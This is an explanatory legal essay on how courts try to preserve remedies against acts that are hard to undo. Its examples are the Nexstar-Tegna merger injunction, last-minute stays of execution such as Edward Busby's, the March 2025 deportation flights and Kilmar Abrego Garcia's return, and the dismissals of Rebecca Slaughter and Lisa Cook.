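Nexstar owns more local television stations than anyone else in the United States, and in August 2025 it agreed to buy Tegna for $6.2 billion. Cable and satellite distributors pay local stations to carry their programmes. If a station's owner and a distributor cannot agree on a fee, the distributor's customers lose the channel, and some switch to another provider. An owner with two popular stations in a city can threaten a bigger blackout and so demand a higher fee.

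Nexstar and Tegna both owned stations affiliated with the four big networks in 31 local markets. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the judge found that their combined share exceeded 30 per cent in all 31 and 50 per cent in 16 of them. He also used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share:

**HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

If four stations with different owners each have 25 per cent of a market, the index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If two of them merge, it becomes 50² + 25² + 25², or 3,750. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, a merger is presumed to harm competition if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. The rises in the 31 markets ranged from 413 to 3,433.

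California was investigating the merger while federal officials were still reviewing it. According to its brief, California asked the companies on 10 and 11 March 2026 to agree not to close for a time, and they never gave a substantive answer. Nexstar had told investors in February that it expected to close by the second half of the year. On 18 March, California and seven other states sued to stop the merger, and so did the satellite company DirecTV. The states sent Nexstar the complaint and again asked it to delay closing.

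The next day the Justice Department closed its investigation, and the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) approved the transfer of Tegna's broadcasting licences. It also waived the rule that one owner's stations may reach no more than 39 per cent of the country's television households. According to the states, Nexstar announced minutes later that the deal had closed. When the states gave notice that they would seek a restraining order, Nexstar replied that "the relief sought in your Complaint is no longer available".

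That was true only of an order forbidding the closing. On 27 March Judge Troy Nunley granted DirecTV a temporary restraining order against further integration, and on 17 April he issued a preliminary injunction under the usual four-part test. He found that integration would itself cause irreparable harm because it would make Tegna harder to divest after a trial.

The injunction is a detailed hold-separate order. Tegna must have its own management and operate as it did before closing, with at least as many staff. Nexstar may not hire, dismiss or transfer Tegna's employees, or influence its programmes, newsrooms or negotiations with distributors. Firewalls must keep Tegna's commercial secrets from Nexstar. Nexstar may still do what an owner must do, such as meet debt obligations and appoint Tegna's officers, but the officers cannot be current or recent Nexstar employees.

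In May Nexstar's chief executive, Perry Sook, told investors that Tegna's board consisted of Nexstar executives and that the courts had approved this. The plaintiffs asked for details on 22 May. Plaintiff States and DIRECTV's *Plaintiffs' Notice and Motion for Clarification of Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) says the companies took three weeks to disclose that all five directors were current or former Nexstar executives. The board had chosen Tegna's chief executive and approved a revised budget.

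Nexstar argued that the injunction mentioned only officers, not directors. It also said that its chief executive and finance chief needed seats on its subsidiary's board because securities law makes them personally certify the group's accounts. Nunley rejected both arguments in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order* (2026) of 6 August. The injunction referred to officers because Nexstar's own request had used that word, and the law did not require executives who certify accounts to sit on a subsidiary's board. Three of the five directors had no duty to certify the accounts.

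He also criticised Nexstar for a lack of candour because it had never told him that it put three of its officials on the board on 20 March, the day the plaintiffs asked for a restraining order. He barred Nexstar personnel from the board, ordered monthly disclosure of its minutes and budget changes, and told the parties to propose a system of outside monitoring. Nexstar said it would comply (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*).

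Nearly 16 weeks had passed since the injunction. A hold-separate order leaves the buyer owning a company it must not control, and the plaintiffs cannot easily see what happens inside that company. In this case, they learned of the problem partly because Sook mentioned it to investors.

Nexstar has appealed but, by the states' account, does not dispute that the merger is probably unlawful or that some injunction is justified. It wants the order limited to the 31 markets where the companies overlapped, or to fees and newsroom staffing there. It also denies that the states have standing. The states reply that Nexstar first proposed a narrower order less than 24 hours before the hearing, and they argue that nobody has shown that a company made up of only the stations in those markets could compete or find a buyer.

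*Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that a three-judge panel heard the appeal on 17 November. No ruling had appeared by early December. DirecTV had already raised the board dispute with the court, according to Law360's *DirecTV Says Tegna Board Issue Proves Injunction Is Needed*. The trial is set for 6 July 2027.

The appeal also matters for a separate challenge to the FCC's approval. On 28 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that approval. TV Technology's *D.C. Court Denies Emergency Stay of Nexstar/Tegna Merger* reports that the court pointed to Nunley's injunction, which reduced the immediate harm. If the Ninth Circuit narrows the injunction, the challengers will lose some of the protection the D.C. Circuit relied on.

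### Separating companies by mistake

An order to separate two companies can also be wrong, and can be as hard to reverse as a merger. In 2001 Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, acquired about 98 per cent of the shares of its rival Legrand through a public offer. European rules allowed it to buy the shares before the European Commission approved the merger, as long as it did not use their voting rights. The Commission prohibited the merger that October and in January 2002 ordered Schneider to separate from Legrand.

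Schneider challenged both decisions and meanwhile agreed to sell Legrand to a group of investors. The contract let Schneider withdraw until early December if it won in court. On 22 October 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance annulled the prohibition and, as a result, the order to separate the companies. It found that the Commission had made serious errors in analysing markets outside France and had not given Schneider a fair chance to answer one of the main objections about France.

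The Commission then reopened its review and raised new concerns. Schneider gave up and completed the sale in December. It sued the Commission for about €1.66 billion, and in 2007 won the right to part of the loss it had made on the sale. In 2009 the EU's highest court reversed most of that judgment, because Schneider could have kept Legrand and waited for the new decision. Schneider could recover only the cost of taking part in the reopened review.

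Illumina had a similar experience. In September 2024, ten weeks after Grail became independent, the same court ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the deal. The Commission withdrew its decisions and the fine, but the companies stayed separate. The Commission's mistake was not the only reason for the separation, because Illumina had also faced an order from the FTC.

In both cases the authority had required the buyer to keep the company separate during the review. That made the companies easy to separate, and it would have made them easy to merge if the authority had changed its mind. The irreversible step was the sale to new owners. A court can reduce the risk of an irreversible mistake by postponing the sale until the appeals are over, as long as the hold-separate order stays in force. But the acquired company's future then stays uncertain for longer, so good employees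 may leave and the owner has little reason to invest.

### Should courts leave closed deals alone?

The first argument for leaving completed mergers alone is certainty, as it is for bankruptcy plans. If a court could undo a merger at any time, buyers would pay less for companies and hesitate to improve them. Undoing a merger also loses any savings from cutting duplicate functions and adds the cost of rebuilding them. Brandeis faced the same problem with the Oklahoma railway shops.

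The need for certainty is a weak argument against undoing a merger when the buyer closed during a challenge. Nexstar and Illumina both knew that someone was trying to stop them, and Nexstar acted at its own risk under the old rule about defendants who have notice of a suit. JELD-WEN had a better argument, because the Justice Department had looked at its deal and four years passed before Steves sued. But federal inaction had never legally settled the matter. Since *California v. American Stores* (1990), states and private plaintiffs have been able to ask for divestiture even when federal officials are satisfied.

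The lost savings are real but easy to exaggerate. In TV Technology's *Nexstar to 9th Circuit*, Nexstar puts its unrecoverable losses from the injunction at more than tens of millions of dollars, and rising daily. At a hypothetical $15 million a month, the 15 months from the restraining order to the trial would cost $225 million, which is a serious sum but under 4 per cent of the purchase price. Some of the savings would also come from merging newsrooms, which the judge counted as a harm to viewers. And because a buyer can increase the cost of separation by integrating faster, a court that gave this cost decisive weight would reward companies for rushing.

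Meta has the strongest argument that companies need certainty about closed mergers. The FTC had reviewed both of its purchases, and Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it, so Meta built most of what a court would now be separating. The FTC also waited until 2020 to challenge the 2012 purchase, which let Meta rely on it for eight years. The FTC could answer that nobody knew in 2012 how important Instagram would become. That is a reason to keep the power to challenge old mergers, but it also shows that an early review may reveal little. Boasberg's ruling shows how much the market can change before a late challenge ends.

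## What happens when the act is an execution?

A court could in principle still have made Meta sell Instagram more than a decade after the purchase, but no court can undo an execution. The prisoner's death makes the appeal moot, and the remedies available to someone like Mrs Hale, a rebuilt house or a payment, are worth nothing to him. The only effective remedy is a stay beforehand, so courts argue mostly about who should get one and how late a prisoner can ask for it.

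### How a date creates an emergency

In Texas the court that imposed the sentence sets the execution date, usually at the prosecutor's request and at least 91 days ahead. In Florida the governor chooses both the prisoner and the date and need not explain either choice, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2026), a research group critical of how the death penalty works in practice. The Justice Department sets the dates for federal prisoners.

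Most prisoners have spent years in court by then. After the ordinary appeal, they file petitions for habeas corpus, first in state courts and then in federal ones, asking a judge to rule that the state is holding or punishing them unlawfully. Federal judges normally expect the state courts to rule on a claim first. With only weeks left, the lawyers cannot wait for each court in turn, so they file in several at once. They may also sue over the method of execution and ask the governor for mercy.

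Neither a late filing nor the Supreme Court's agreement to decide the same legal question in another prisoner's case stops an execution by itself. Unless a judge orders a stay, the execution can go ahead before the question is decided.

Some claims cannot be brought much before the execution date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that a state may not execute a prisoner whose mental illness prevents him from rationally understanding why he is to die. The test concerns his state of mind as the execution approaches, so an examination from ten years before is of little use. In 2023, the Supreme Court refused to stay the execution of Johnny Johnson, a mentally ill man in Missouri. Justice Sotomayor objected that no court had yet meaningfully investigated his competence.

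### Four votes and five

The Supreme Court takes a case if four of its nine justices want to hear it, but a stay of execution needs five votes. Four justices can therefore think a prisoner's case worth deciding and be unable to keep him alive until the Court decides it. The Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025) describes an old custom in which a fifth justice would cast a "courtesy vote" for a stay when four had voted to hear a case.

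Louisiana planned to execute Jessie Hoffman, a Buddhist, with nitrogen gas. He argued that the gas would prevent the meditative breathing his faith required at death. No justice cast a fifth vote for a stay, so the Court refused one on 18 March 2025, and Louisiana executed him that day. The Center counts four votes for hearing his case, but that may be more than the record shows. Only Justice Neil Gorsuch gave reasons. The other three indicated only that they would have granted the stay (Dallas, 2026, *There was a surge in executions in 2025*).

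### The rules on late claims

Posner's formula, which weighs each side's possible harm by its probability, works badly for executions. A wrongful execution is so much worse than a few months' delay that nearly every prisoner could obtain a stay each time an execution was scheduled, and states could almost never carry out a death sentence. The Supreme Court has responded by considering the prisoner's conduct as well as the strength of the claim.

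The US Supreme Court began with a rule that partly protected prisoners. *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) let appeal courts speed up capital cases by considering the appeal together with the request for a stay of execution. But if a first habeas appeal was substantial enough to hear, the court had to decide it before an execution could make it moot. A prisoner on a second or later petition had to show substantial grounds for relief to get a stay.

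In *Gomez v. U.S. District Court* (1992), Robert Harris challenged California's gas chamber as cruel shortly before he was due to die in it. Federal judges issued a series of stays in a single night, the last after guards had strapped him into the chamber. The Supreme Court lifted them all and forbade any federal court to issue another without its permission, and California executed him that morning. The Court reasoned that Harris could have sued more than a decade earlier, and that judges may count such a delay against a prisoner.

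Two later decisions let prisoners bring ordinary civil rights suits over the method of execution but made stays harder to get. David Nelson sued three days before his scheduled execution, in which Alabama planned to cut into his flesh to find a usable vein. In *Nelson v. Campbell* (2004) the Court allowed the suit, but stated a strong presumption against a stay when the prisoner could have sued early enough for a court to decide the case without one. In *Hill v. McDonough* (2006) it added that a prisoner seeking a stay must show a significant possibility of success. Clarence Hill had been on the gurney in Florida, with the lines in his arms, when the Court stayed his execution. He won the right to sue that June, but in September the lower courts held that he had sued too late for another stay, and Florida executed him before any court had decided whether its drugs were lawful.

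Russell Bucklew had a rare disease and feared he would choke on his own blood during a lethal injection. He lost five to four in *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), partly because he had not shown that another method was available and would be much less painful. Gorsuch wrote for the majority that last-minute stays should be "the extreme exception, not the norm" (quoted by the Death Penalty Information Center). Sotomayor answered in dissent that there are "higher values than ensuring that executions run on time".

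These rules make sense when the prisoner has held back a claim, but they work poorly when the claim is new, or when the state has changed its execution drugs or set the date at short notice.

### Overnight in Terre Haute

In June 2020, after 17 years without a federal execution, the US government scheduled Daniel Lewis Lee's for 13 July, four weeks away. He and other prisoners were already suing over its plan to use a single drug, pentobarbital, which they said would fill their lungs with fluid while they could still feel it. On the morning of 13 July, a judge in Washington halted the execution so that she could consider the claim.

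At about two the next morning, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Barr v. Lee* to lift her order. The majority thought the prisoners were unlikely to win, because states had used the drug in more than 100 executions and the experts disagreed about its effects. It quoted Gorsuch's line about last-minute stays. The dissenters objected that the government had created the urgency and that the Court was deciding a serious question without proper argument. Lee lay strapped to a gurney for about four hours while lawyers dealt with another order. He died shortly after eight. Relatives of his victims had opposed the execution.

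Twelve more federal executions followed in six months. Lower courts granted Lisa Montgomery several stays in January 2021, and her lawyer described seeing them "picked off one by one" within 48 hours.

In January 2025 the Justice Department withdrew the pentobarbital procedure after its review found significant uncertainty about whether the drug causes unnecessary suffering. A new administration disagreed, and in April 2026 the department called for the drug's return, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. The medical question was therefore still in dispute long after the 13 prisoners had been executed, when an answer could no longer help them.

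### How often does the Supreme Court intervene?

States executed 47 people in 2025, the most since 2009. Dallas found that 34 of them had asked the Supreme Court for a stay. The Court granted none, and only six of the orders noted any disagreement among the justices. Dallas counted only people who were executed, so the count would miss any lasting reprieve, but the Death Penalty Information Center confirms that the Court refused every request it received that year. Of the 13 who never made a final request, only four had chosen to give up their appeals.

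Stays were rare before that too. The Center calculates that 9 per cent of prisoners received one in the Court's 2010 to 2017 terms and 4 per cent in the 2018 to 2024 terms. States' requests have gone the other way. From 2011 to 2017 the Court granted 40 per cent of their requests to lift a lower court's stay. Between October 2018 and early June 2026 it granted 21 of 23, according to Vladeck, in *Why Did the Court Deny Lovelace v. Lee?*

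In *The Demise of the Death Docket*, the same law professor, Vladeck (2026), counted three executions that the Court had blocked and ten that it had unblocked from its October 2020 term to April 2026. The most recent block was in July 2024, and the Court had refused at least 75 requests after that. Since April, it has unblocked at least two more executions, those of Edward Busby in Texas and Christa Pike in Tennessee.

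Executions in 2026 picked up after a slow start. There were 16 in the first half of the year, and *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (Lotz, 2026) put the total at 24 by early September. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) gives 153 from 2022 to 19 November 2026. Subtracting the 18, 24, 25 and 47 executions in 2022 through 2025 leaves about 39 for 2026. Florida carried out 20 of them, a state record, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year* (2026).

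These figures do not show how many of the refused claims had merit. Other courts had usually rejected them first, and states presumably ask the Court to lift a stay only when they think they can win. Still, the change since 2018 is large, and the arrival of new justices in that period is a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement in the states' legal arguments.

### Edward Busby

A Texas jury sentenced Busby to death in 2005 for the robbery, kidnapping and murder of Laura Crane, who was 78. Three years earlier, in *Atkins v. Virginia*, the Supreme Court had barred the execution of intellectually disabled people and left the states to decide who qualifies. The definition requires a low IQ, usually around 70 or below, along with serious difficulty with everyday life and onset in childhood.

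Busby's scores ran from 74 to 81. His own expert testified at trial that he was not disabled, and he did not raise the issue in his first state petition. When he later raised it, the state courts rejected it as an abuse of the process. In 2015 the federal district court refused to pay for an expert, under a local rule that the Supreme Court undermined three years later. He obtained a supporting report for a later state petition, and in 2021 Texas's highest criminal court halted his execution so that a judge could consider the claim.

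The state's expert then said she could not dispute the diagnosis. Prosecutors proposed findings that would have changed the sentence to life imprisonment, but the judge rejected them and the state's highest criminal court agreed. Busby went back to federal court, where Texas now defended the death sentence.

By then the Supreme Court was considering *Hamm v. Smith*, an Alabama case about how to treat several IQ scores above 70. It had heard argument in December 2025 and would normally rule by early July, but Busby's execution was set for 14 May.

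On 8 May 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges reached three different conclusions in *Busby v. Guerrero*. James Graves would have granted Busby relief. Priscilla Richman would have refused both relief and a stay. Stephen Higginson voted for a temporary stay until the Supreme Court decided *Hamm*, a decision he expected "any day or, at most, in weeks".

Texas asked the Supreme Court to lift the stay on the Monday. The Texas Attorney General's *Reply in Support of Emergency Application to Vacate Stay of Execution* (2026) argued that *Hamm* could not help Busby. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 generally stops federal courts from hearing the same habeas claim twice. It also makes them judge a state court's decision by the law at the time, so in the state's view a 2026 ruling could not show that the Texas courts had been wrong in 2025.

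In *Guerrero v. Busby* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court granted the request to lift the stay of execution that Thursday without giving reasons. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, called the stay a "modest, responsible step" and could not understand why the Court would not tolerate "even a brief delay". Justice Kagan would also have left the stay in place. ABC News' *Supreme Court clears way for Texas to carry out 600th execution* reported that Busby's lawyers filed another request with the Fifth Circuit that evening. Lowrey's *Supreme Court Clears Way For Execution Of Texas Man* (2026) reported that Busby was dead at 8:11 p.m.

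### Would *Hamm* have saved him?

A week later, on 21 May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* in one sentence, without ruling on IQ scores. Justice Sotomayor, concurring, explained that nobody in the case thought the Constitution required a particular formula for combining scores, and that the lower courts had never properly examined the question.

The dismissal gave Busby nothing new to rely on and would have removed Higginson's reason for the stay. Higginson would then have had to side with one of his two colleagues. He had written in a footnote that he was "mindful" of the deference federal judges owe to state findings, which suggests that Busby would probably have lost.

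That is only a probability, though. The dismissal left in place a decision that Joseph Smith, the Alabama prisoner, was intellectually disabled, although his five IQ scores ranged from 72 to 78 and the trial judge called it a close case. Smith's scores were a little lower than Busby's, but the more important difference was that a federal judge had heard Smith's experts afresh, whereas a state judge had found against Busby and federal judges had to defer to that finding.

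The justices may already have known on 14 May that *Hamm* would settle nothing, though they did not say so. That knowledge would make their order easier to defend. Keeping the stay until the dismissal would have made Texas wait a week, plus the three months or so needed for a new date, in a case that had already lasted two decades.

### Executions that courts did stop

A stay can keep a prisoner alive long enough to benefit from a later ruling. Richard Glossip received a stay from the Supreme Court in May 2023, with Oklahoma's support. In February 2025 the Court ordered a new trial because prosecutors had let false testimony stand. The Court also blocked the execution of Ruben Gutierrez of Texas in July 2024, and he won a ruling the next June that he could sue for DNA testing. Neither ruling declared the prisoner innocent, but both came after the dates on which the men had been due to die.

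State courts can also halt executions. Texas convicted Robert Roberson of killing his two-year-old daughter, largely on evidence of shaken baby syndrome, a diagnosis that many doctors now dispute. In October 2024 a committee of legislators subpoenaed him to testify four days after his scheduled execution, and the Texas Supreme Court halted the execution on the night it was due. The court later ruled that legislators could not use a subpoena to block an execution. In October 2025, a week before his next execution date, the state's highest criminal court granted a stay and sent the case back to the trial court, because it had recently overturned another conviction based on the same diagnosis.

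In Jeffery Lee's case, mootness became an argument against the state. After a trial, a federal judge permanently barred Alabama from executing him with nitrogen. Alabama appealed, and on 11 June 2026, the day set for the execution, it asked the Supreme Court to let the execution proceed while the appeal was pending. Vladeck, who filed a brief against the request, pointed out that killing Lee would end Alabama's own appeal. The Court refused the request, with three justices dissenting. The U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25A1381* (2026) shows that the request, both sides' arguments and the refusal all came on the same day. No justice explained the order, so Vladeck could not tell whether the mootness point had persuaded any of them. Alabama has since said it will use lethal injection instead.

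Christa Pike, by contrast, survived because her execution failed, which is the only reason her claim did not become moot. On 30 September 2026 a federal appeal court voted two to one to delay her execution in Tennessee to consider whether the courts had taken proper account of her claims of childhood sexual abuse. Witnesses had already gathered at the prison. Chandler and Hall (2026) reported in *US Supreme Court clears way for Christa Gail Pike’s execution in Tennessee* that the Supreme Court lifted the stay that day without explanation, over three dissents, and that the state's execution order was due to expire at midnight. Staff gave her two rounds of the drug over more than two hours and then stopped, News From The States (2026) reported. She was alive in hospital the next day.

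### Orders from The Hague

An international court has even less power to delay an execution. The German brothers Karl and Walter LaGrand killed a bank manager in Arizona in 1982. Officials did not tell them that a treaty, the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, entitled them to contact their consulate. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. On 2 March, the evening before Walter was due to be executed, Germany applied to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states.

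The next day, the court ordered the United States to do everything it could to keep Walter alive until the court had ruled. Germany took the order to the US Supreme Court, which declined to act, citing the late filing and doubts about its own jurisdiction. Arizona executed Walter that night. In 2001 the international court held that its interim orders were binding and that the United States had broken this one. The practical remedy was for future defendants. The United States would have to review the case of any German given a severe sentence without this consular notice.

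An international ruling came in time to help José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas for the murder of two girls, but US courts did not enforce it. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans, including his. The Supreme Court held in March 2008 that this judgment did not bind Texas unless Congress passed a law to enforce it, and that the president could not impose it alone. In July the international court ordered a halt to his execution. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to enforce the judgment, but on 5 August the Supreme Court refused a stay by five votes to four because it thought the bill's passage too remote a possibility. Texas executed him that evening. In January 2009 the international court found that the United States had breached its July order.

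### Delay and error

Supporters of strict limits on stays point out that a guilty prisoner gains from every month of delay, however weak the claim, so a lawyer has reason to hold an argument back until a judge has no time to examine it. Victims' families wait for decades. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in Gutierrez's case, wrote of "egregious delays endemic to capital litigation". Busby's history supports part of this complaint, since he had litigated his disability for well over a decade and lost repeatedly. But the courts' refusal to pay for an expert had caused some of the delay.

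The opposing argument is that errors often take a long time to find. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that a death sentence is more likely to end in a lesser punishment than in an execution. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4 per cent of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. A court that corrects such a mistake after the execution can correct only the record. South Carolina electrocuted George Stinney, a Black boy of 14, in 1944, and a judge threw out his conviction 70 years later.

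A state can also leave evidence unexamined. Rodney Reed is on death row in Texas for the murder of Stacey Stites, and prosecutors have refused to run DNA tests on the belt used to strangle her. The Supreme Court declined to hear his latest appeal in March 2026. The three dissenters warned that Texas would probably execute him without anyone learning whose DNA is on the belt.

The concern about delay justifies penalising a prisoner who could have sued earlier. It is a much weaker justification for executing someone while a court is about to answer a relevant question, because the state controls the timing of the execution. Officials could avoid many of these emergencies by setting the date a few months later. If Texas had scheduled Busby's execution for August, it could have defended his sentence after *Hamm* was decided.

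## Can people who have been deported or dismissed be put back?

A court can usually still order a deported person's return or a dismissed official's reinstatement, because the person is usually alive and the job usually still exists. After Texas executed Edward Busby, no court could have corrected a mistake in his case. Whether an order to return or reinstate someone works depends partly on things the court does not control, such as a foreign government's cooperation or the dismissed official's willingness to come back.

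In *Nken v. Holder*, the case behind the usual test for stays, the Supreme Court held that deportation alone is not irreparable harm, because someone who wins an appeal from abroad can return. The government's lawyers had told the justices that officials helped such people to come back, but in 2012 they admitted that there had been no reliable procedure for this. Immigration officials issued a directive that year on how to "facilitate" a return, mainly by giving the person permission to board a plane and enter the country. That can help someone who is free to travel, but it does little for someone in a foreign prison.

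### The flights of 15 March 2025

On 14 March 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation applying the Alien Enemies Act to Venezuelans whom the government considered members of the gang Tren de Aragua. The 1798 law lets a president deport citizens of a hostile country during a war or invasion. Lawyers who suspected such a move sued on behalf of five detainees the next morning, before the White House had published the proclamation. Their case, *J.G.G. v. Trump*, went to Judge James Boasberg in Washington.

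| Washington time | In court | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Before dawn | Five Venezuelans sue | |
| About 9.40 a.m. | Boasberg bars the government from deporting the five | |
| Shortly before 4 p.m. | | The White House publishes the proclamation |
| 5 p.m. | A hearing begins on protecting everyone the proclamation covers | |
| About 5.25 and 5.45 p.m. | Boasberg pauses the hearing so that the government's lawyer can ask about flights | Two planes leave Texas |
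| About 6.45 p.m. | Boasberg tells the lawyer that any planes in the air must return | Both planes are outside US airspace |
| About 7.25 p.m. | A written order bars the government from removing anyone covered | |
| About 7.35 p.m. | | A third plane leaves Texas |
| Around midnight | | The first planes reach El Salvador after a stop in Honduras |

The government deported 137 men under the proclamation that day. It has said that everyone on the third plane had an ordinary deportation order.

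The first two planes had already taken off when Boasberg gave his spoken order to turn them round, but they did not reach El Salvador until about five hours later. American officials still had custody of the men during the stop in Honduras. The written order did not include the instruction to turn the planes round. The government later argued that the written order forbade only "removing" the men, and that it had already removed them when the planes left US airspace.

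Baude, Bray and Levy note in *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis* that appeal judges disagreed about whether the order was clear. They say this disagreement may not be decisive, because there is precedent for punishing a litigant whose otherwise legal act frustrates an order the court might make later, and they think these flights fit that description.

El Salvador held the men in a maximum-security prison until a prisoner swap with Venezuela in the summer of 2025 (CNN, 2026). The swap, a diplomatic deal, returned them to Venezuela rather than to the United States. Boasberg has since ordered the U.S. government to help some of them contest their removal, and CNN reported that the D.C. Circuit was reviewing that order.

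### The order of 19 April 2025

On 7 April the Supreme Court set aside Boasberg's March order by five votes to four, because detainees had to bring habeas petitions in the district where they were confined. But it ruled that the government must give them notice in time to do so.

On the evening of 17 April, officials at a detention centre in northern Texas began handing Venezuelans notices in English saying that the government would deport them. Lawyers had already sued on behalf of two of the men in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*. At 12.34 a.m. on Good Friday, 18 April, they asked the local federal judge to protect everyone in the same position. Early that afternoon they asked him to rule by 1.30 p.m. When he had not ruled by 3.02 p.m., they appealed to the Fifth Circuit and then applied to the Supreme Court as well. They also asked Boasberg to intervene, and he held an evening hearing but concluded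 that he no longer had the power to help. Officials had taken some detainees to an airport that afternoon and then brought them back.

Shortly before 1 a.m. in Washington, the Supreme Court ordered the government not to remove anyone in the group until further notice. Justices Alito and Thomas dissented, and Alito objected that the Court had acted in the middle of the night without hearing from the government. In May the Court extended the protection, seven to two. It reasoned that if the men had reached a foreign prison, the government might have argued that no American court could help them. It also held that giving the men about 24 hours' notice, without telling them how to object, was inadequate.

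The lawyers acted quickly both times, but in March the government published its proclamation about an hour and a half before the first plane left. In April it had to warn the detainees, and even a poor warning gave the lawyers time to reach the Supreme Court. The April order also came while the men were still in Texas, and it left much less room to dispute what it required.

A judge can sometimes preserve the chance of a remedy after a deportation flight has left by ordering the government to keep the person in US custody. In May 2025 the government was flying eight men towards South Sudan when a judge in Boston found that it had violated his order to let people object first. He required the government to keep custody of the men, and it held them at a US base in Djibouti for about six weeks. The Supreme Court then suspended the judge's original order, and the men arrived in South Sudan in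 July.

### Bringing back Kilmar Abrego Garcia

The third plane on 15 March carried Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran who lived in Maryland. In 2019 an immigration judge had barred the government from deporting him to El Salvador, where a gang had threatened his family. The government admitted in court that sending him there was an error.

On 4 April, Judge Paula Xinis ordered the government to "facilitate and effectuate" his return within three days. The Supreme Court ruled on 10 April, with no noted dissent, that she could require the government to facilitate his release from custody in El Salvador and to handle his case as if it had never sent him there. The Court was less sure that she could order the government to "effectuate" his return. A court can order American officials to try to bring someone back, but ordering them to succeed might require them to reach a particular result with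 a foreign government, and the Constitution leaves diplomacy mainly to the president.

The two sides then disagreed about what "facilitate" meant. The government read it much as the 2012 directive did, as requiring it to let Abrego Garcia in if El Salvador chose to free him. The Fourth Circuit said the word requires active steps. Senior officials kept saying he would never come back.

He came back on 6 June, 83 days after the flight. The Justice Department had charged him with smuggling migrants, based on a traffic stop in 2022, and El Salvador released him when the United States presented an arrest warrant. El Salvador was therefore willing to cooperate once the US government asked. In another case around the same time, a judge ordered the government to facilitate the return of a Guatemalan man who was in hiding but not in prison, and he landed in the United States 12 days later.

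Abrego Garcia's life remained unsettled after his return. The 2019 ruling protected him only from deportation to El Salvador, and the government tried to send him to a series of African countries instead. According to ABC News' *A timeline of key events in Kilmar Ábrego García's fight* (2026), officials told him within minutes of his release from a Tennessee jail that they meant to deport him to Uganda. They detained him again until a judge ordered his release. In May 2026 a judge in Tennessee dismissed the smuggling case, finding evidence of vindictive prosecution, and the government appealed.

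An October hearing on whether the government could send Kilmar Ábrego Garcia to Liberia was abruptly cancelled, Associated Press' *A hearing on Kilmar Ábrego Garcia’s deportation case is abruptly canceled* (2026) reported. The government then told the court that he could leave for any country willing to accept him, and he flew to Spain on 24 November. On arrival he said he felt "free of everything evil" that had followed him, according to News From The States' *‘Free of everything evil’* (2026).

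The courts undid the error to the extent that he got the hearings he should have had. But 19 months later, despite having won in the Supreme Court, he was living in a third country rather than the one he had been deported from.

### Contempt

When nobody can restore the earlier position, a court can still punish those who changed it in defiance of an order. Boasberg found in April 2025 that there was probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt over the flights. The Supreme Court had already set his order aside, but people must obey an order until a court lifts it.

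A divided D.C. Circuit panel threw out that finding in August. In November the full court declined to restore it, but Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025) reported that several judges thought Boasberg could resume his inquiry. He resumed it, but in April 2026 another divided panel told him to stop, as JURIST's *US appellate court ends contempt inquiry over migrant deportations* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs argued in the ACLU's *Contempt Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the ruling shielded officials from investigation by a prosecutor as well as by the judge. On 22 June the full court vacated the ruling and agreed to hear the case.

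The appeals court heard three hours of argument on 29 September. Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) reported that the government argued that only a prosecutor may investigate a crime, and that many of the judges seemed sceptical. Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* adds that the government wanted Boasberg simply to refer Kristi Noem, the former homeland security secretary, for contempt and move on. No ruling had appeared by early December, more than 20 months after the flights.

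Lederman (2026), in *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, accuses senior Justice Department officials of plotting to disable judicial review. If that is right, contempt is a weak deterrent. Baude and his co-authors point out that a judge normally refers criminal contempt to a federal prosecutor, who works for the same administration, and that the president can pardon anyone the court convicts. But they do not think judges are powerless, because the administration eventually brought Abrego Garcia back and has never claimed a right to ignore the courts.

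### One official out and one in

Dismissed officials are easier to bring back than deported men because they are nearby and no foreign government is involved. Even so, two officials Trump dismissed in 2025 had very different experiences. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the FTC, and Lisa Cook is a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Congress had allowed the president to dismiss either of them only for cause.

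| | Rebecca Slaughter | Lisa Cook |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 18 March 2025 | 25 August 2025 |
| Reason given | None that the statute recognised | Alleged mortgage fraud before she took office |
| First order in her favour | 17 July 2025, a final judgment | 9 September 2025, a preliminary injunction |
| In office during the case | About ten days | Throughout |
| Supreme Court, 29 June 2026 | Lost, six to three | Kept her post for now, five to four |

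Slaughter won in the trial court and twice returned to work, but appeal courts soon suspended the judgment each time. In September 2025 the full Supreme Court suspended the judgment until it could decide the case. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), objected that the Court was letting the president do what its own precedent forbade. That precedent, *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), had upheld the same protection for members of the same commission.

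Cook sued within days and got an injunction 15 days after the dismissal. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the injunction. When the government applied to the Supreme Court, the justices left her in office and scheduled oral argument, so she continued to vote on interest rates.

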